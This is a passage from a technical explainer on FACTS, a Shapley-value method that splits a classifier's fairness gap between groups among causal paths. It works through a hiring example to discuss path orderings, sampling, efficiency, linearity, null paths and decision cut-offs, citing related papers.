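The first bracket is the increase in $h$ when $p$ is switched on after the paths in $T$. The second is the increase when $p$ is switched on after every other path outside $T$. In an ordering where $T$ is the set of paths before $p$, those other paths come after $p$, so the second bracket is the increase in the reverse ordering. Each ordering has one reverse, so averaging either bracket over all orderings gives the ordinary Shapley value of $h$ for path $p$. The weights $1-q$ and $q$ add up to 1, so $\Phi(p)$ equals this Shapley value for any $q$.

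For example, α adds 0.04 in the ordering αβγ and 0.24 in the reverse, γβα. If group 1 makes up 90% of applicants, the FACTS figure for αβγ is 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.22, and the figure for γβα is 0.1 × 0.24 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.06. These differ from the original 0.04 and 0.24, but their average is still 0.14.

The second bracket belongs to the dual game, which values a team by how much the full group would lose without it, $w(T) = v(P) - v(P \setminus T)$. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) gives this definition and cites the general result that a game and its dual have the same Shapley values. In the hiring example, we therefore get the same division whether we start with group 0 and switch the paths on or start with group 1 and switch them off. The amount of interaction does depend on the starting point. The separate effects sum to 0.20 less than the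 gap when we start with group 0, and to 0.32 more than the gap when we start with group 1.

Contributions for individual applicants do depend on $q$. If group 1 made up 90% of applicants, a random substitute would usually match our applicant's group, and α's contribution for her would fall from 0.333 to 0.067. For a member of group 0 with the same noise terms, α's contribution would fall from −0.333 to −0.600. The difference between the two applicants is 0.667 under either mix of groups. An analyst can therefore compare $\Phi$ between two employers whose applicants differ only in the mix of groups, but should not compare the contributions for individual applicants between them.

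The argument uses the same $h$ for both groups, which requires the noise to be independent of group membership. If the noise included family wealth and wealth differed between the groups, each group would have its own function, $h_1$ or $h_0$. The contribution would then be $1-q$ times the Shapley value of $h_1$ plus $q$ times that of $h_0$, so it would depend on the group sizes.

### Twenty-four ways to divide one effect

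Researchers who study medical causes arrived at the same average before FACTS, without starting from game theory. Daniel and colleagues wanted to divide the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure among four paths: through body mass index, a liver enzyme, both, or neither. Each path's effect has eight versions, so choosing one version per path gives $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible sums, only 24 of which always equal the total effect.

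Four paths can be switched on in 24 orders, and each successful sum corresponds to one of them. The first path's effect is measured with none of the other paths on, the second's with one on, the third's with two, and the fourth's with all three. The hiring example has three paths, so it has only six such divisions of the gap.

Faced with 24 equally valid answers, Daniel and colleagues propose "summary" effects that average them. Write $E_{ijk}$ for a path's effect when the other three paths are in the states $i$, $j$ and $k$, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The summary effect is

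$$\frac{1}{4}\big(E_{000} + E_{111}\big) + \frac{1}{12}\big(E_{100} + E_{010} + E_{001} + E_{110} + E_{101} + E_{011}\big).$$

A given path comes first in 6 of the 24 orderings and last in another 6, so $E_{000}$ and $E_{111}$ each have weight 6/24. Each of the other six versions occurs in two orderings and has weight 2/24. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that the Shapley weight $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before a given player in a random ordering. With $n = 4$ players, this weight is also 1/4 when $S$ is empty or contains all three others, and 1/12 otherwise. The summary effects are therefore Shapley values, although Daniel and colleagues do not cite Shapley.

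With a single mediator, they interpret the summary effects as the direct and indirect effects that a particular randomised experiment would show, but they are "not aware of a similar intuitive interpretation" for two or more mediators. Likewise, the 0.22 for path β is a fair share of the gap if we have no reason to prefer one ordering to another, but no single experiment on applicants would measure it.

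For this reason, Daniel and colleagues recommend reporting how much the versions vary as well as their average. In the hiring example, the standard deviation across the six orderings is 0.086 for α and 0.072 for both β and γ. For γ, the standard deviation is larger than the contribution of 0.06.

Different orderings can give much more similar results in real data. Using records of 1,275 Russian men, Daniel and colleagues estimated that heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by 7.63 mmHg. Estimates for the path through the liver enzyme alone ranged from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg across its eight versions, and estimates for the direct path ranged from 5.07 to 5.25. There was little evidence of interactions, so all 24 divisions looked alike and would have supported the same conclusions. The choice of ordering would have mattered much less than the statistical uncertainty, since the 95% interval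 for the total effect ran from 3.89 to 11.37.

There are alternatives to averaging. Where one condition is a natural baseline, such as the standard treatment in a drug trial, Daniel and colleagues suggest that effects with all other paths off may be the easiest to interpret. Gao and colleagues instead report interactions between the exposure and the mediators as separate terms, which the summary effects do not have. They note that these interactions are often considered very important for public health. With two mediators, their approach produces ten components, which preserve more information than four path effects but are harder to take in.

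### The number of orderings, and sampling

The number of divisions grows extremely fast with the number of mediators. If $n$ mediators are causally ordered and every earlier variable influences every later one, a path can include or skip each mediator, so there are $2^n$ paths. Each ordering of the paths gives one exact division, for a total of $(2^n)!$. In their conference slides *Causal mediation analysis with multiple causally-ordered mediators*, Daniel, De Stavola and Cousens (2013) list 2 divisions for one mediator, 24 for two, 40,320 for three and about $2.1 \times 10^{13}$ for four. According to *Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators* (2020), a single path's effect also has $2^{2^n - 1}$ versions, or 128 for three mediators.

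An exact calculation can evaluate each set of paths once instead of going through every ordering, because many orderings share the same sets. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) points out that the formula, taken literally, needs $2 \cdot n!$ evaluations of the value function for $n$ players, and recommends storing values for reuse. With three paths, this replaces 12 evaluations per path with 8 for all of them together. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) reports exact Shapley values for 14 factors in a climate model, which required $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ model evaluations, whereas 14 factors have about 87 billion orderings. But even the number of sets soon becomes too large. Five fully connected mediators produce 32 paths and more than four billion sets, and FACTS has to recompute the features of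 everyone in the data for each set.

The usual solution is to draw some orderings at random, record the increase for each path, and average the increases. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) notes that this estimate is unbiased and that its error shrinks with the square root of the number of orderings, so halving the error takes four times as many. One ordering of $n$ paths needs only $n + 1$ evaluations to give an increase for every path, because each step reuses the value computed in the previous step. For 32 paths, 100 orderings take 3,300 evaluations.

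Pan and colleagues use 100 orderings in their experiments. If we drew 100 at random in the hiring example, the standard error would be about 0.009 for α and 0.007 for β and γ, which is accurate enough to rank the three paths. Sampling error only moves credit between paths, since the increases within each ordering add up to the same total. It comes entirely from interactions, so a path that adds the same amount in every ordering has no sampling error.

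These figures assume that every ordering is equally likely to be sampled. Pan and colleagues combine their sampling with a breadth-first search, which works through a graph level by level, and do not report whether this makes all orderings equally likely. If it favoured some orderings, more samples would bring the estimate closer to an average weighted towards them.

Pairing each sampled ordering with its reverse is a simple way to reduce the error. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* shows that this helps when a factor's increases in the two orderings are negatively correlated, but can increase the error when the correlation is positive. In the hiring example, pairing helps for all three paths. Path α adds little when it comes first and a lot when it comes last, so averaging the two removes most of the variation. With 50 pairs, which take as much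 computation as 100 separate orderings, the standard error falls to 0.004 for every path.

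## Efficiency: the path contributions add up to the gap

The three contributions in the hiring example, 0.12, 0.22 and 0.06, add up to the gap of 0.40. Pan and colleagues call this property efficiency and state it for any set $P$ of active paths:

$$\sum_{p \in P} \Phi(p) = \Delta.$$

The proof combines algebra that holds for every classifier and every graph with a statistical assumption that can fail. When the path contributions don't add up to the gap in practice, the assumption is the first thing to check.

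### The proof

The algebra concerns one person and one ordering. With three paths, the changes in the prediction add up to

$$\big[v(p_1) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \big[v(p_1, p_2) - v(p_1)\big] + \big[v(P) - v(p_1, p_2)\big] = v(P) - v(\emptyset).$$

Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and the sum telescopes to $v_x(P) - v_x(\emptyset)$. This holds for every ordering, so it also holds for the average over orderings. Since $v_x(P)$ is the person's actual prediction $f(x)$, their path contributions add up to $f(x) - v_x(\emptyset)$.

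Now average within each group and subtract:

$$\sum_{p \in P} \Phi(p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0]}_{\Delta} \; - \; \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[v_x(\emptyset) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[v_x(\emptyset) \mid A=0]\big)}_{r}.$$

The first difference is the gap if $f$ gives the final yes-or-no decision. If $f$ gives a probability, the first difference is the difference in average scores, which Begley and colleagues describe as the expected gap of a classifier that decides at random with that probability. An employer who invites everyone with a score above 0.5 may have quite a different gap.

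The remainder $r$ is the difference between the groups when every path is off. The prediction then depends only on the substitute group value, the person's noise terms and any features that lie on no path. Since the substitute has the same distribution for everybody, $v_x(\emptyset)$ has the same average in both groups, and $r$ is zero, if the noise terms and the off-path features are jointly independent of the group. In the hiring example with equal groups, that average is (0.08 + 0.48)/2 = 0.28.

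Without the assumption, the contributions add up to $\Delta - r$. The feature-based method does not have this problem, because it gives the empty set the same value for everyone. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020), which gives credit to the arrows of a causal graph, does not have it either. It explains the difference between one person's prediction and that of a chosen background person, and its contributions add up to that difference by algebra alone. FACTS needs the assumption because it compares groups while keeping each person's noise.

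Sampling the orderings does not change the sum, as *New allocation rule based on graph structures* (2025) also notes for a Shapley value for networks. But if the program estimates the same intermediate value twice with different random substitutes, or uses different orderings for different paths, the terms no longer cancel and the sum can be wrong.

### When the noise differs between the groups

The way an analyst recovers the noise can by itself violate the assumption. Wang and colleagues define the noise of a continuous variable as its actual value minus the fitted equation's prediction, and Pan and colleagues use the same method for data of mixed types. These residuals can average zero in both groups and still depend on the group.

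Suppose a screen accepts everyone who scores above 65 on a test. Scores follow a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 5 in group 0, and with mean 60 and standard deviation 10 in group 1. The acceptance rates are about 0.00 and 0.31, so the gap is 0.31. The only path is group → score → prediction. If we switch this path off, members of group 1 keep their more widely spread residuals. With groups of equal size, their average acceptance rate is then 0.19, compared with 0.08 for group 0. A gap of 0.11 remains, so the path's contribution is 0.20 instead of 0.31.

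We can fix this by using a person's rank within their own group as the noise. Someone in the top tenth of group 1 then corresponds to someone in the top tenth of group 0. Ranks have the same distribution in both groups, so $r$ is zero and the path's contribution is the full 0.31.

For a yes-or-no variable, the record only narrows the noise to a range. If the equation gives an applicant a 70% chance of experience and she has none, her noise could be any number between 0.7 and 1. Wang and colleagues draw several numbers from that range and average the results. Every number in it reproduces the actual record, so $v_x(P)$ remains correct. But if the fitted chance is too low for one group, more of its members have experience than the equation predicts, and too much of the group's noise falls in the lower part of the scale from 0 to 1. The noise then depends on the group, and $r$ will usually differ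 from zero.

### What efficiency adds to one-at-a-time measurements

*Explaining by Removing (2020)*, a survey of methods for explaining models, lists two simple alternatives to the Shapley value. One can include a single feature and leave out all the others, or remove a single feature and keep all the others. Many popular tools, such as permutation tests, remove one feature at a time. In the hiring example, as we saw, the gap is 0.40, but the path contributions add up to only 0.20 if we include paths one at a time and to 0.72 if we remove them one at a time.

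Both errors come from interactions between paths. The formula for the invitation rates has two pairwise terms of 0.04 and a three-way term of 0.12. Switching paths on alone misses all three terms, which total 0.20. Switching paths off one at a time counts each pairwise term twice and the three-way term three times, because switching off any path in a term removes the whole term. Adding these to the single-path effects of 0.20 gives 0.20 + 2 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.12 = 0.72.

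The errors can also go the other way. Wang and colleagues use the example of an output that is 1 if either of two inputs is 1. This is like a screen that accepts applicants with either a degree or experience. If an applicant has both, removing one alone doesn't change the result, so the removal measure gives each a value of 0, even though removing both would lead to rejection. Including only one gives it a value of 1, so the two values add up to 2. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, which add up to the actual change of 1.

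Rescaling does not solve the problem. Daniel and colleagues discuss an earlier approach by Albert and Nelson, who measured each path's effect with all other paths off and reported it as a proportion of the sum of these effects. In the hiring example, this would give 20% to the path through the degree alone, 80% to the path through experience alone and nothing to the path through both. These percentages add up to 100, but they are shares of 0.20, the sum of the separate effects, rather than of the actual gap. Under FACTS, the three paths' shares of the actual gap are 30%, 55% and 15%.

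### How close the sum comes in practice

Pan and colleagues tested efficiency in 2021 with the relative shortfall

$$\frac{\big|\sum_p \Phi(p) - \Delta\big|}{|\Delta|}.$$

The experiments used synthetic data, COMPAS, and Adult, a set of US census records with sex as the protected attribute. A small neural network and an XGBoost classifier, which combines many decision trees, were trained on each dataset. For comparison, an ordinary path-specific effect was also computed for each path separately, and these effects were added up. The table gives averages over five random splits of the data.

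| Data | FACTS, neural network | FACTS, XGBoost | Separate effects, neural network | Separate effects, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Synthetic, non-linear | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Adult | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

On COMPAS, the sum of the separate effects differed from the gap by more than half the gap's size. Pan and colleagues do not report how much of this difference is due to interactions and how much to non-causal paths.

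FACTS has an advantage in this comparison because its contributions must add up to the gap whenever the assumption about the noise holds. Comparing the synthetic and real data is more informative. For the synthetic data, the analysts knew the true graph, and the FACTS sum was off by only 1%. For Adult they borrowed a graph from earlier work, and for COMPAS they estimated one and corrected it by hand. On these two datasets the sum was off by 6% to 15%, although the largest error is also the least certain (0.15 ± 0.07).

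The shortfall also depends on the classifier, because a difference in noise matters only to the extent that the classifier responds to the affected features. The two COMPAS figures can therefore differ even though they come from the same data, and a low shortfall for one classifier doesn't guarantee a low shortfall for another.

### What a shortfall can diagnose

The published measure takes an absolute value, so a reader cannot tell whether the contributions explain too little or too much of the gap. An auditor can recover the sign by computing $r$ directly, which means switching off every path, averaging the predictions within each group and subtracting one average from the other. This requires no orderings. If $r$ is positive, group 1 keeps an advantage that none of the listed paths explains. The cause could be a missing arrow, a poorly fitted equation, an unrecorded influence that is more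 common in one group or, in small samples, chance.

But the size of the remainder doesn't reliably indicate the size of the mistake. The table below shows what would happen in the hiring example, with equal groups, if the analyst used a wrong graph but fitted its equations perfectly.

| Graph | Degree alone | Experience alone | Both | Sum | Remainder $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0 |
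| No arrow from group to degree | – | 0.24 | – | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| No arrow from degree to experience | 0.14 | 0.24 | – | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Arrow from experience to degree instead | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |

If the analyst omits the arrow from group to degree, FACTS treats the degree as an off-path feature and never changes it. With all paths off, a graduate's chance of experience is (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4. The invitation rate is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 in group 1 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in group 0. The remaining difference of 0.16 is 40% of the gap, which is large enough that the analyst should notice it.

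Omitting the arrow from degree to experience removes a path from the list, but the sum falls only 0.02 short. The analyst now predicts experience from group alone. Each noise term alone is still independent of the group, but the two terms are correlated because graduates have experience more often, and the correlation is stronger in group 1. The proof therefore needs both terms to be jointly independent of the group. The relative shortfall is under 6%, slightly less than the best result on real data in the test by Pan and colleagues.

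With the arrow between degree and experience reversed, there is no shortfall. *Causal Discovery with General Non-Linear Relationships Using Non-Linear ICA (2019)* explains that, unless we restrict the form of the equations, we can always write either of two variables as a function of the other and independent noise. Darmois gave such a construction in 1952, according to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models (2023)*. Pan and colleagues rely on a result of this kind to show that suitable equations exist. Because we can write such equations for either direction of an arrow, a perfect sum cannot confirm which direction is right.

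For the same reason, a remainder of zero does not show that the gap is causal. FACTS also counts non-causal paths, so in the example of the company that ignores religion, it can attribute the whole gap to religion ← education → decision and leave no remainder. A spurious effect of zero, by contrast, means that the relation is purely causal, as *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting (2026)* notes.

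A later paper, *Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025), compares each person's prediction with the one they would receive in a "fair world" where the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. It uses Shapley values to divide part of the difference among the arrows from the protected attribute to the features, and reports the unexplained rest as a separate intercept. The intercept serves a similar purpose to $r$ but is not identical to it, because it also reflects the difference between two trained models.

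For mortgage applications in Louisiana, the average score of non-white applicants was −0.249, and the three paths accounted for only −0.067 of it. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that unrecorded features or direct discrimination could be responsible for most of the disadvantage. In data on law students, by contrast, two paths accounted for −0.133 of Black students' average of −0.149, mostly through admission test scores. An auditor who saw only the path contributions, rescaled to total 100%, would miss this difference.

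Their parts also add up by construction even if the graph is wrong. In a simulation, Bothmann and colleagues left out an arrow from the protected attribute to another variable. The mean squared error of the estimated scores rose from 0.011 to 0.024 with one estimation method and from 0.012 to 0.017 with another. Checking the sum would not have revealed either increase.

### The same total from different shares

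Efficiency does not determine a unique division of the gap, even when the graph is right and the equations are perfect. In the hiring example, the contributions add up to 0.40 in each of the six orderings, but the path through the degree alone gets 0.04 in two of them and 0.24 in two others. A rule that gave the entire 0.40 to one path would also be efficient. Contributions of opposite sign can also cancel in the total.

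Some researchers use only one ordering. *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways (2026)* divides a total effect among $K$ mediators and a direct path in a fixed sequence, and describes the result as "fundamentally order-dependent". *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts (2025)* shows that when paths are switched off in sequence, the first mediator's component contains its own effect and every interaction that involves it. For the same reason, the path through the degree alone gets 0.24 in the hiring example when we switch it off first.

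*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general reason for caution. It covers linear methods whose feature values add up to the prediction, including the standard Shapley method. For moderately rich classes of models, such as neural networks, it proves that these values can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. The theorems are about features, not paths, but the paper's practical advice to decide what you want to know and then evaluate the model directly applies to both.

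## Linearity: contributions for combined classifiers

Efficiency concerns one classifier at a time, but organisations often combine several classifiers or correct an old one instead of replacing it. Linearity lets us work out the path contributions for the combination from those of its parts. If a classifier is the weighted sum $c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2$, then for every path $p$

$$\Phi_{c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2}(p) = c_1\,\Phi_{f_1}(p) + c_2\,\Phi_{f_2}(p).$$

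The classifiers do not have to be linear. A weighted sum can include the original hiring screen, which multiplies degree by experience, or a neural network.

### The proof

Pan and colleagues prove the property by following the classifier through the definition of $\Phi$:

1. Take one person, one set $T$ of switched-on paths and one substitute group value. The structural equations give the resulting features without using the classifier, so $f_1$ and $f_2$ receive the same features. The combined prediction is $c_1$ times the first prediction plus $c_2$ times the second.
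2. Averaging over the substitute values preserves weighted sums, so $v_x(T)$ for the combination is the same weighted sum of the two separate values.
3. A path's contribution for this person is an average of differences between such values. The orderings and their weights do not depend on the classifier, so the contribution is a weighted sum too.
4. $\Phi(p)$ is the average contribution in group 1 minus the average in group 0, and both classifiers face the same two groups.

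Unlike efficiency, linearity doesn't require the noise to be independent of the group. It holds even if the graph is wrong, as long as we use the same graph throughout, so it can't help us find mistakes in the graph. It also holds exactly for sampled estimates if we use the same orderings and the same substitute values for every classifier.

### Averages and random choices

Suppose the employer has two simpler screens, one that invites everyone with a degree and another that invites everyone with experience. As before, α is the path through the degree alone, β the path through experience alone, and γ the path through both.

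For the degree screen, α accounts for the whole gap of 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, and the two unused paths get zero. For the experience screen, the invitation rate is 0.14 with all paths off, 0.36 with only β on, 0.18 with only γ on, and 0.52 with both on. Path β adds 0.22 if it comes before γ and 0.34 if it comes after, which averages 0.28. Path γ adds 0.04 or 0.16, which averages 0.10.

If the employer tosses a fair coin for each applicant to decide which screen to use, linearity gives the contributions without any further calculation.

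| Screen | α | β | γ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree only | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Experience only | 0 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Fair coin, or average score | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

The last row also applies if the employer averages the two screens' outputs into a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and we measure the gap in average scores. An applicant with just one qualification has a 50% chance of an invitation with the coin flip and a score of 0.5 with averaging, so each group's average is the same either way.

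In *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2017) compare picking a classifier at random for each decision to courts assigning each case to a randomly selected judge. They show that if every classifier in a collection accepts both groups at equal rates, picking among them at random also gives both groups equal acceptance rates.

Linearity can also help explain a correction to an existing classifier. Begley and colleagues keep the original model $f$ and train an adjustment $\delta$ to make $f + \delta$ fairer. The Shapley values of $f$ and $\delta$ then add up to those of $f + \delta$, so the values for $\delta$ show where the correction acted. Training adjusts the log-odds, but they define $\delta$ as a difference between two probabilities. If $\delta$ were the log-odds adjustment instead, the Shapley values for the probabilities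 would not add up, because adding log-odds does not add probabilities.

*Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (Franks and Miroshnikov, 2025) uses the same idea to save computation. Its method searches through a large family of models, each consisting of a trained model minus a weighted sum of fixed functions. If the explanation method is linear, it only needs to explain the trained model and each function once, and those explanations can be combined to explain any model in the family.

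### What has to stay the same

The contributions must come from the same graph and the same structural equations. Suppose one analyst explains the degree screen with the correct graph, and another explains the experience screen with the arrow between degree and experience reversed. The second analyst finds only one path to experience and gives it the whole 0.38. Averaging their results gives 0.20 for α, 0.19 for β and nothing for γ. These figures still add up to the correct total of 0.39, but they are not the contributions under either graph.

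The list of paths must also include those of every classifier. For example, the adjustment used by Begley and colleagues may take the protected attribute as an input, which creates a direct path from group to prediction. An analyst applying FACTS to the adjustment would have to add this path to the original model's list as well, with a contribution of zero.

Finally, the gap must be a difference between averages over fixed groups. Equal opportunity meets this condition because the people whose true outcome is favourable are the same for every classifier. Positive predictive value fails it because it is the share of accepted people whose true outcome is favourable, and each classifier accepts different people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that a random choice among classifiers may not have equal predictive values across groups, even if each of the classifiers does.

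Linearity also fails for ratios. Franks and Miroshnikov define the adverse impact ratio as the protected group's selection rate divided by the other group's. It is 0.40/0.80 = 0.50 for the degree screen and 0.14/0.52 = 0.27 for the experience screen, which average 0.38. Choosing between the screens by coin flip gives a ratio of 0.27/0.66 = 0.41. For the same reason, we can average path contributions but not their percentage shares of the gap, unless the gaps are equal.

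The difference and the ratio between two groups' selection rates can move in opposite directions. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, study the allocation of scarce resources to people whose scores exceed a cut-off. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation but different means, the ratio of selection rates grows roughly exponentially as the cut-off rises. One of their simulations uses means of 0.8 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. With perfectly accurate scores, raising the cut-off from 1 to 3 increases the ratio from 1.7 to 4.0 but shrinks the difference from 0.18 to 0.01. Path contributions add up to the difference, so their total would shrink while the ratio more than doubled.

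Linearity fails for absolute gaps because they discard the sign. In an example from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, one classifier accepts two thirds of women and no men, and another accepts one third of men and no women. Using the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3 gives everyone the same acceptance rate, 2/9. The weighted signed gaps sum to zero, but the weighted absolute gaps sum to 4/9.

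### A cut-off after averaging

An employer who averages two scores usually wants a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the employer invites only applicants whose average score exceeds one half. This requires both qualifications, so it is the original screen, with contributions of 0.12, 0.22 and 0.06. The experience path contributes most to the gap in decisions, with 0.22, although the degree path contributed most to the gap in scores, with 0.20. An auditor who averaged the contributions of the two screens and applied the result to the final decisions would wrongly identify the degree path as the largest contributor.

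If the employer also invites applicants who score exactly one half, either qualification is enough. This screen equals degree + experience − both, so by linearity its contributions are 0.28, 0.06 and 0.04, which sum to a gap of 0.38. The degree path accounts for almost three quarters of the gap. The same scores can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether the employer invites applicants who score exactly one half.

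This does not contradict linearity, which holds whether $f$ is a probability or a thresholded decision, both of which Pan and colleagues allow. A decision based on an average score is generally not the average of the separate decisions, so it is not the weighted sum that linearity covers.

Averaging over cut-offs does connect scores and decisions. If we draw the cut-off uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a person with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of exceeding it. A score is therefore the average of the decisions over all cut-offs, so by linearity each path's contribution to the score gap is the average of its contributions to the decision gaps. In the hiring example, cut-offs below one half admit people with either qualification, and cut-offs above it require both. For α, the average contribution is (0.28 + 0.12)/2 = 0.20, as in the first table. Franks and Miroshnikov use a similar average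 of absolute gaps to measure bias before anyone has chosen a cut-off.

The gap can change much more than it does here. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that the gap in scores and the gap in decisions after a cut-off at one half can differ by almost 1, and that no constant rescaling can correct this. If one group's scores are just below the cut-off and the other's just above, a tiny gap in scores becomes a gap of nearly 1 in decisions. If both groups' scores are well above the cut-off, a gap in scores can disappear from the decisions. Ferrara likewise objects that Lundberg's feature-based method, which compares group means, is neither sufficient nor necessary to establish demographic parity.

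Individual explanations also depend on which model output is explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compare the log-odds, the probability and the accept-or-reject decision from a single model with two features. The most important feature, and even the sign of its Shapley value, can differ between these outputs. When the output is the decision, a small change in a person's features near the cut-off can greatly change the Shapley values.

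A deep ensemble of image classifiers averages the probabilities from several neural networks and then chooses the likelier class. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, compared ensembles of ten networks with the average of their members. When the task was to classify faces as young or old, the ensemble's parity gap between men and women was 0.022 larger than its members' average, and its accuracy was also 0.022 higher. Picking one of the ten networks at random for each image would leave the gap at the members' average, so the increase comes from averaging before the decision. In chest X-ray data, however, ensembling changed the parity gap by at most 0.002. The researchers found evidence that the increase arises when the networks disagree more about one group than about the other.

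### How a cut-off changes each path

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) give an extreme example in *Mind the Gap*. A company has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. It trains a system whose only input is the applicant's gender, so every woman scores 0.49 and every man 0.51. With a cut-off at 0.5, the company hires every man and no woman, and the gap grows from 0.02 to 1.

To trace such changes, they define the margin complement as the decision minus the score:

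$$M = \mathbf{1}(S \ge t) - S,$$

where $S$ is the score, $t$ is the cut-off and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A man in this example has a margin complement of 0.49 and a woman has −0.49. The decision is always $S + M$, including in hypothetical cases where we change someone's group. Since averages are linear, the direct, indirect and spurious effects on the decision each split into an effect on the score and an effect on the margin complement.

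We can do the same for the FACTS paths. In the hiring example with a cut-off just above one half, the margin complement is −0.5 for applicants with exactly one qualification and 0 for everyone else.

| | α | β | γ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Margin complement | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Decision | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

The cut-off barely changes the gap but moves 0.08 from the degree path to the experience path. The three-way split by Plecko and Bareinboim would show only a 0.01 rise in the indirect effect.

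They want regulators to consider the two parts separately. US discrimination law can allow an employer to use a variable correlated with a protected attribute if the business needs it. Under what they call weak business necessity, differences in the true outcome may carry over into the score, but the cut-off must not add to or reduce them. Strong business necessity puts no limit on the effect of the cut-off.

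A rule studied on intensive care records from a Boston hospital reserves acute care for the half of patients with the highest predicted risk. The direct effect of race made Black patients less likely to receive this care, while the indirect and spurious effects made them more likely to receive it. The cut-off reinforced the existing difference for all three effects.

### Contributions that nearly cancel

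Suppose the employer also offers traineeships to applicants with exactly one of the two qualifications. This rule equals degree + experience − 2 × both, since the last term removes people who have both. Linearity gives its contributions:

- α: 0.40 + 0 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.16
- β: 0 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.22 = −0.16
- γ: 0 + 0.10 − 2 × 0.06 = −0.02

The gap is −0.02, because 38% of group 0 and 36% of group 1 receive an offer. An auditor who looked only at these nearly equal rates would miss two opposing effects. Members of group 1 more often have a degree, which tends to qualify them, but they also more often have experience, which disqualifies graduates. The contributions are better reported as the original figures, because as percentages of the gap they would be −800%, 800% and 100%.

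Amri-Jouidel and colleagues interpret signed contributions in the same way. If the overall gap is positive, positive contributions widen it and negative ones offset it. Offsetting also occurs in trained models. After Begley and colleagues corrected their census model, the contributions of marital status and other features remained, but those of sex and relationship almost completely offset them. Pan and colleagues found that their method for making a classifier fairer can keep two paths with opposite contributions to reach a low gap. They call this possibly "odd" and attribute it to using disparity as the only measure of fairness.

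A balance of this kind can break when only one cause changes. If group 0 had group 1's chances of experience at each level of education, its rate of traineeship offers would fall from 38% to 28%, and the gap would become 0.08 in favour of group 1. If group 0 instead had group 1's access to degrees but kept its own chances of experience, its rate would rise to 66%, and the gap would become 0.30 in favour of group 0.

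## Nullity: a path that never matters gets zero

All three hiring paths affect the decision for at least some applicants. A causal graph can also contain paths that affect nobody, and the third property of FACTS concerns these null paths. Pan and colleagues state it like this: if

$$v_x(T \cup \{p\}) = v_x(T) \quad \text{for every person } x \text{ and every set } T \text{ of other paths,}$$

then $\Phi(p) = 0$. Their graphs have an arrow from every input feature to the prediction, so null paths appear whenever the classifier ignores an input that differs between the groups.

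The condition covers every set of paths that can come before $p$ in an ordering, so $p$ adds zero in every ordering, and its average over the orderings is zero. Its average contribution in each group is therefore zero, and so is the difference between the groups. The proof doesn't require the noise to be independent of the group, and it holds for any weighting of the orderings.

A path is null only if it adds nothing to every set of other paths. In the hiring example, the path γ (group → degree → experience → prediction) adds nothing when it comes first, but it adds 0.04 after α (group → degree → prediction) and 0.16 after both α and β (group → experience → prediction). An auditor who tested γ only by itself would wrongly call it null. With $n$ paths, there are $2^{n-1}$ sets to check for each path.

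Looking for an arrow that carries no influence is usually quicker, since one such arrow makes the whole path null. Suppose the application form also asks how far applicants live from the office. The answers differ between the groups, but the screen does not use them. The path group → distance → prediction is then null, and the other contributions stay at 0.12, 0.22 and 0.06. However, a path can matter even if it passes through a feature the screen does not use. For the screen that uses only experience, γ passes through degrees and still contributes 0.10 to the gap, because degrees lead to experience.

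### Unused according to which calculation?

Feature-based methods have a similar property, but its meaning depends on the value function. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) distinguishes the model $f$ from the set function $v$ and points out that the Shapley value guarantees a zero only for a feature that never changes $v$.

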